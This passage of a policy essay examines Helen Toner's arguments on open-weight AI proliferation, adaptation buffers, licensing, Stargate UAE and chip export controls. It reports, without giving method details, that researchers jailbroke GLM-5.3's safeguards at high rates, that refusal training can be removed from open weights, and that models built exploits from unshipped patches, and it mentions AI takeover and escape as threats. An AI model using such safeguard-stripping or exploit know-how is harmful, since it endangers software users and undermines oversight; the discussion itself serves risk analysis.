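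All of these figures leave out the beginning of Toner's buffer, which starts with a clear forecast of the ability rather than the first model that has it. They may also leave out some time at the end, because GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary laptop, and an attacker who finds a flaw still has to build an attack around it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the example of a Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 could exploit to steal files from a user's computer. The attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

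But a forecast can get the date badly wrong. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability. Anyone who planned by that trend would have expected the first model this capable around November 2026, more than two months after an open model had come close to matching Mythos Preview.

Defensive measures can take much longer than five months. One of Toner's examples, the DNA screening rules, began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The White House published a screening framework the following April. Its first deadline was set for 26 April 2025, 18 months after the order, and it bound only federally funded buyers, who are part of the market. In May 2025, a month after Toner's essay, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Open models may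 lag by a different amount in biology than in hacking, but a government that waited for the first dangerous model before starting on a rule like this would probably finish too late.

Software companies can move much faster. Mozilla, for example, releases a new version of Firefox about every four weeks. Even that may be too slow once a capable open model is available. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

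### The restricted releases of 2026

Instead of putting Mythos Preview on general sale, Anthropic gave access to selected cyber defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they describe the restriction as a head start for defenders. The April announcement, which Lambert quotes, had already warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", which suggests that the head start was planned and not a later excuse for failed secrecy.

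This is very close to what Toner proposed. Anthropic expected the ability to spread, held it back for a while and put defenders to work in the meantime. It is unclear how much safer this made anyone, because the number of vulnerabilities found does not measure how many fixes reached users before the end of August.

Defenders had time to prepare mostly because Z.ai was behind, and Z.ai's own delay was much shorter. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026) and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety checks (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Two weeks is enough to test a model but not to overhaul a power company's security.

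Safeguards did little once the weights were released. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI makes the same general point about open models. Developers of these models can't monitor or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

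OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls this a permanent approach, in contrast to Z.ai's temporary one. A permanent rule looks more like nonproliferation, but this one applies only to the companies' own models, and someone who fails to register can download GLM-5.3 instead. So the rule keeps only the newest skills out of reach, which gives society a series of short buffers.

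The time to prepare for the next jump in AI hacking ability has already started. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike AISI's older test networks, this one had strong security controls and no weakness planted for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra was out by early October, so if open models keep trailing by four to seven months, an open model could match it in the first half of 2027.

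It is hard to say whether the Mythos buffer prevented much harm, because if little goes wrong after a dangerous ability spreads, the defenders may have used their time well or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it", after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October".

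The figures on harm are mixed:

- Polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. The September poll came only weeks after GLM-5.3's weights.
- British organizations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator from July to September, the most in any quarter, Martin (2026) found in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*. Security firms blamed data extortion as well as AI, and GLM-5.3 was downloadable for only about a third of that period.
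- In late October most of the important hacks were still the work of security testers and had caused no major damage, as Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* (2026), adding that "we are playing on borrowed time".
- By December some security firms were turning away clients because they couldn't keep up with attacks. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that AI was getting the blame, though not everyone in the industry agreed.

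So far this looks like a security industry under strain, not the catastrophe in step four. That fits Toner's view that adaptation is possible but needs far more effort than it is getting, and gives less support to the idea that restricting access could have kept working. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now limit these skills to well-meaning users.

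### Limits and objections

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. If several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, during economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

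The objection that buffers are too short has become stronger since Toner wrote. When she described the lag between closed and open models as "months or years", a lag of years was still possible. In hacking it is now well under one year, and large public programs rarely finish in that time. But short buffers are at least as much of a problem for nonproliferation, which would have to hold for decades. They are a better argument for starting preparations from forecasts, before the first dangerous model exists, and for building defenses that don't depend on knowing which attack will come, such as better disease monitoring or tested recovery plans.

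Attack may also beat defense in some areas, however much time defenders get. A fast-spreading engineered virus could kill many people before anyone made a vaccine. The risk depends too on how many people attempt attacks. People can already do terrible damage with ordinary tools but very rarely try, which suggests that intent limits attacks at least as much as ability. This is somewhat reassuring for hacking, where most attacks are survivable, but much less so for biology, where one successful attack might be catastrophic.

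Toner's essay doesn't address who bears the burden while society adapts. Once a company builds a dangerous ability, everyone else has limited time to prepare. During the Mythos buffer, Anthropic chose which defenders got a head start, and a small hospital outside the program had to wait for others to fix the software it used. The people an attack would hurt never agreed to any of this. Strict nonproliferation has a similar problem, since its surveillance would also fall on people who had no say, but a fairer form of adaptation would at least pay for the defense of those who can't afford it.

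If governments could agree to slow AI development, they might have more time to adapt. The argument about falling costs doesn't rule this out, because a slowdown would target the frontier, where only a few developers with enormous computing clusters are involved. Toner thinks chip controls and verified agreements between the US and China are much more realistic for slowing those developers than for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. GLM-5.3 would remain available, and open models would keep catching up with the closed models that already exist. But a slowdown would delay the next dangerous ability, giving defenders time to finish preparing for the previous one.

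## Who should control advanced AI: openness, company oversight and chip exports

Toner's case against nonproliferation was part of a wider concern that many plans for making AI safe would put a great deal of power in very few hands. She described this concern on 12 May 2025 in *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, which the online magazine AI Frontiers also published as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). In June she criticized a plan to build one of the world's largest AI computing sites in an autocracy.

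### Dynamism and stasis

Toner takes the terms "dynamism" and "stasis" from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". Stasis is a regulated world that values stability and control, where people with new ideas have to justify them to boards and commissions. This division differs from the one between left and right. In the trade debates of the 1990s, free-traders were dynamists, and their opponents included people on the right who worried about sovereignty and people on the left who worried about social justice.

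Critics often call AI safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk. Toner thinks this is very wrong, because the advocates she knows are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks the critics are really bothered by the advocates' habit of answering danger with central control. She doesn't consider AI safety inherently stasist (favoring control over open-ended change), but she gives several examples of AI safety ideas that are.

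The most extreme idea comes from "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilization. He argues that a general defense against black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps before anyone had drawn one. Toner calls this probably her least favorite paper on existential risk, though she allows that Bostrom may have meant it as an exploration rather than a recommendation. If pure black balls exist, she thinks humanity is probably finished anyway. She suspects that many dangerous inventions are gray, meaning their risk depends on the society around them, and that the surveillance would do harm even if no black ball is ever drawn.

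Many people in AI safety have also assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and ideally only one. Fewer developers could coordinate more easily if they got close to human-level AI without knowing how to align it, and would be easier for governments to oversee. Toner hears the same assumption when people ask each other for a "theory of victory". Most answers involve a single project building the technology first, and put off the question of what happens next.

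Her other main example is the 2023 push to make companies get a license before training the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that introduced the idea, listed it as one of several options, but people focused on existential risk for months treated it as their standard recommendation.

### Why dynamism needs living, capable people

Toner accepts the objection that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or powerless, and she makes human agency part of what dynamism means. An economy of AI systems inventing and competing would not count as dynamic if people had no say in it. By this definition, both an AI takeover and a group of people using AI to seize and keep power would threaten dynamism. Concentrating power to prevent these disasters would also be a failure, so avoiding catastrophe is only the first step.

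This clarifies the goal but not what to do when reducing one danger increases the other. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. A single closely guarded project might be the lesser evil if the chance is 50%, but at 0.1% it would probably create more danger than it removed.

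Supporters of a single project could add that extinction is permanent, while people can break up a monopoly later. That argument is strong if they can, but a government with very advanced AI might be able to watch and police its population without much human cooperation, which would make it unusually hard to remove.

Toner told Wiblin that her view is the more pessimistic one, though people mistake her for an optimist. She doubts that either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible would be safe. She wants anyone who favors concentration to be alarmed to have reached that conclusion, and to explain how they would limit the power they create and later disperse it. Her best hope is that, by luck, AI progresses gradually enough for other developers to catch up and for many people to have access.

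Toner acknowledges that the essay offers no full solution, but she lists Postrel's five rules for a dynamist society and matches some existing AI policy ideas to them.

| Postrel's rule | Toner's matches |
|---|---|
| Let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | None |
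| Permit credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits |
| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Set a framework in which people can create competing, more specific rules | Outside audits |

If a company has to disclose how it tests its models, for example, customers can decide whether to trust it, rivals and researchers can criticize the tests, and everyone can see whether it keeps its promises. In the interview, Toner says she wants perhaps 6 to 18 months of "precautionary friction" before the most advanced models become open.

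Apart from open models, these measures mostly produce information. An audit may show that a company is about to release something very dangerous, but someone still needs the authority to block the release, and the essay doesn't specify who would have it. Licensing is one way to assign that authority, so rejecting it leaves the question unanswered.

### Licensing by another name

In August 2023 Toner helped organize two workshops on how licensing could work. The conclusion was that it was not feasible, "at least at that time". By autumn 2026 the United States had something close to licensing anyway, as Conner (2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare.

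An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) assesses the directive. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies therefore have good reason to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory.

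The government has not published the framework. Conner notes it is unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release details in early November.

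This is arguably worse by Postrel's standards than the licensing Toner rejected, because people can't understand or rely on a rule they can't read. A licensing law would at least have published criteria, and a company could challenge a decision that ignored them. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the outline of a workable system in the same order but faults it for not being mandatory. A published, mandatory rule could address both complaints, though it would still be stasist in Postrel's sense.

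The events of 2026 also make licensing look more feasible in one respect, because the government showed that it can hold back a leading American company's model at very short notice. It has yet to show that it can decide which models to hold back by a standard that outsiders could check, which is probably harder. An American license also would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce those risks only at certain chokepoints.

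### The argument over Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Stargate UAE, the first phase, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented it as the start of a program "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships."

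Toner responded on 6 June with *Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually*, subtitled "The shameless spin around Stargate UAE". Wiblin said the post's account of repression in the UAE had shocked him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner describes banned political parties, mass trials of dissidents, persecution of their families, and an economy that relies on migrant workers with few rights. The democracy watchdog Freedom House gives the UAE 18 points out of 100 and rates it "Not Free", which the Financial Times opinion piece *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'* also notes.

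In the interview Toner considers two ways the project could be good for democracy. The first is that access to a chatbot helps people learn and pursue their own goals, which could matter a lot in a country with censorship. But when a journalist asked an OpenAI executive whether ChatGPT would follow the UAE's limits on speech, Toner recalls the executive answering roughly "we'll see". A censored chatbot could still help people with medicine or schoolwork, but that would be a much weaker basis for claiming that the project is good for democracy.

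The second is that American AI is more democratic than Chinese AI, so whatever helps America compete is good for democracy. OpenAI (2025) contrasted its own "democratic AI" with an "autocratic version" from China in a June policy document. Toner accepts that extra computing power could help the United States. But if the deal gives an autocratic government very powerful AI, she asks why that is better than China having it.

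Much therefore depends on who controls the chips. Toner had heard people compare the Gulf data centers to American military bases, and she thought there might be few downsides if the United States really kept full control. She worried that more Emirati ownership or access might help China, which has close ties to the UAE, obtain or copy advanced chips, and might strengthen a royal family whose priority is to stay in power.

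Later reporting gives some support to the second worry. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. In an autocracy, those agencies include the ones that watch dissidents. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article whose authors wrote a Freedom House report, warns that government investment in AI may enable censorship and surveillance, especially in authoritarian states.

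Companies also argued that China would supply the UAE if America refused, but Toner replies that China couldn't. The reported deal involved hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, at a time when Chinese manufacturers were struggling to meet demand at home. Some of Huawei's most impressive chips relied on parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for a front company, so they were poor evidence of what China could produce. Toner's reply was a good one in 2025, but it will weaken if Chinese production grows.

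There is still a serious case for the deal. America has chips but struggles with permits and its electricity grid, while the Gulf has land and energy, so Toner sees a natural trade. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million across its lifetime. They rank the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive countries for data centers, largely because big projects move fastest there. The ranking supports building in the UAE, but it also suggests that America is a better place to build than its reputation for slow permits implies.

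The deal also gave Washington some influence. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, describes a broader bet that "engagement is better than containment" and can help governments like the UAE's become more liberal. The United States can check concessions on China, but political liberalization is much harder to secure, and a government that already has the chips has less reason to liberalize.

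Toner accepts that countries gain some influence when others use their technology, much as America benefits from Hollywood. But she thinks most foreign customers want help fitting AI into their existing work, which rarely requires a world-class supercomputer. *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) similarly argues that Washington should use AI exports as a tool of statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

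In an online discussion of Toner's essay, one reader broadly agreed with it but objected that it singled out OpenAI, when companies such as Oracle and Cisco had behaved this way for a generation. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the scrutiny by starting as a nonprofit for the good of humanity and then selling this project as a win for democracy. Some suspected that Toner's history on the board had influenced her choice of target. It may have, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI's claim is true. The objection to singling out OpenAI is fairer as a point about scope, because an argument against supplying autocrats applies just as much to Oracle, Cisco and Nvidia. OpenAI's rivals have faced similar criticism. The Intercept (2026) accused Anthropic, which has an investor from Abu Dhabi, of a double standard on authoritarianism.

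War has since affected plans for the project. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources said that by September officials were likely to spread the later phases across the country and were considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

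The first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published on 26 October. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. In November, OpenAI deepened its involvement by signing agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a $20 to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

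The comparison between data centers and military bases is now uncomfortable, since Iran treats both as targets. A network of scattered, partly underground sites would be safer from missiles but could be harder for American inspectors to monitor. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data, which makes the question of who controls the chips more pressing.

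### What chip controls are for

Toner gave her views on competition with China mainly in two 2025 interviews, with 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk. She complained mainly, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that American policymakers have never agreed on what export controls on AI chips should achieve.

Officials first said the chip export controls would limit China's military and its human rights abuses. The controls didn't suit those aims well, because drones use small chips and surveillance tools such as face recognition don't need giant data centers. Officials later said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which Toner thinks makes the most sense because building it takes huge numbers of top chips. Then David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described winning as having a larger share of the chip market. A big sale of Nvidia chips to China is a success by Sacks's standard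 but a failure by the previous one, so nobody can say whether the policy is working until officials choose between the two.

Toner partly blames a political climate in which people could agree on almost nothing except that China was bad. A measure that hurt China could win support without anyone having to explain its purpose.

Toner is much more confident about controls on the machines that make chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and a new competitor could not easily replace it. A ban on selling them is therefore harder to get around than a ban on something like light bulbs, which a country could buy elsewhere. Keeping these machines from China slows its chip industry and leaves it dependent on foreign chips. CSET identified this chokepoint in 2019. Toner thinks the government has since enforced the equipment controls poorly,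 while the argument over chips drew most of the attention.

The lack of a goal also makes it hard to judge the proposal to rent computing power to foreign customers instead of selling them chips. Renting lets American companies earn money and cut off a customer who does something alarming. But it is a poor choice for anyone who wants to sell as much as possible, or to give China as little as possible. Nobody has good evidence on how much these restrictions help Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers. Toner points out that China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the industry, so the extra help may be small.

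Toner agrees that America and China compete on AI, but she doubts they are in a race. A race has a finish line, and AI would have one only if the first country to build self-improving AI gained a lead that nobody could close. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, being slightly ahead at one moment matters much less. China could probably steal the winning model, since Toner doesn't think American companies are on track to prevent the theft. The risk of theft weakens the case for taking risks to finish first, although China would get less use out of the model if it had fewer chips.

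In September 2025, Toner estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the US. Raschka measured a gap of only 93 days in December 2026, but that figure is based on models' test scores and doesn't account for how many chips each country has to run them. Chip controls could therefore be limiting China's use of AI even while its best models catch up.

Toner told ChinaTalk that competition with China was the organizing principle of American national security policy, and that AI was only one part of that rivalry. AI companies now use the rivalry to justify everything from faster data center permits to avoiding regulation. She had expected China's economic and demographic problems to cool it, perhaps in the 2030s, but by 2025 she thought President Trump's unclear policy might cool it sooner.

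Toner saw little groundwork for an agreement on superintelligence. Even the Chinese organizers of one discussion she attended disagreed about whether it should cover only superintelligence or AI development more broadly. At official talks in Geneva in 2024, China met the US delegation of AI experts with specialists in dealing with Americans. Many US diplomats remember a 2015 deal in which China promised to stop stealing companies' trade secrets, then, by most accounts, resumed within months. Progress is likely to be slow for these reasons, so it makes sense to start early and ask for commitments that each side can verify.

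Wiblin raised the problem that if America keeps nearly all the world's AI chips and only rents them out, it gains enormous power over everyone else, including its allies. This concern connects the chip debate to the essay on dynamism. Toner said it was probably "directionally right", but that she hadn't thought about it much. Her objections to supplying the UAE with chips don't apply to a democracy such as Britain, which could reasonably want chips that the US government can't switch off.
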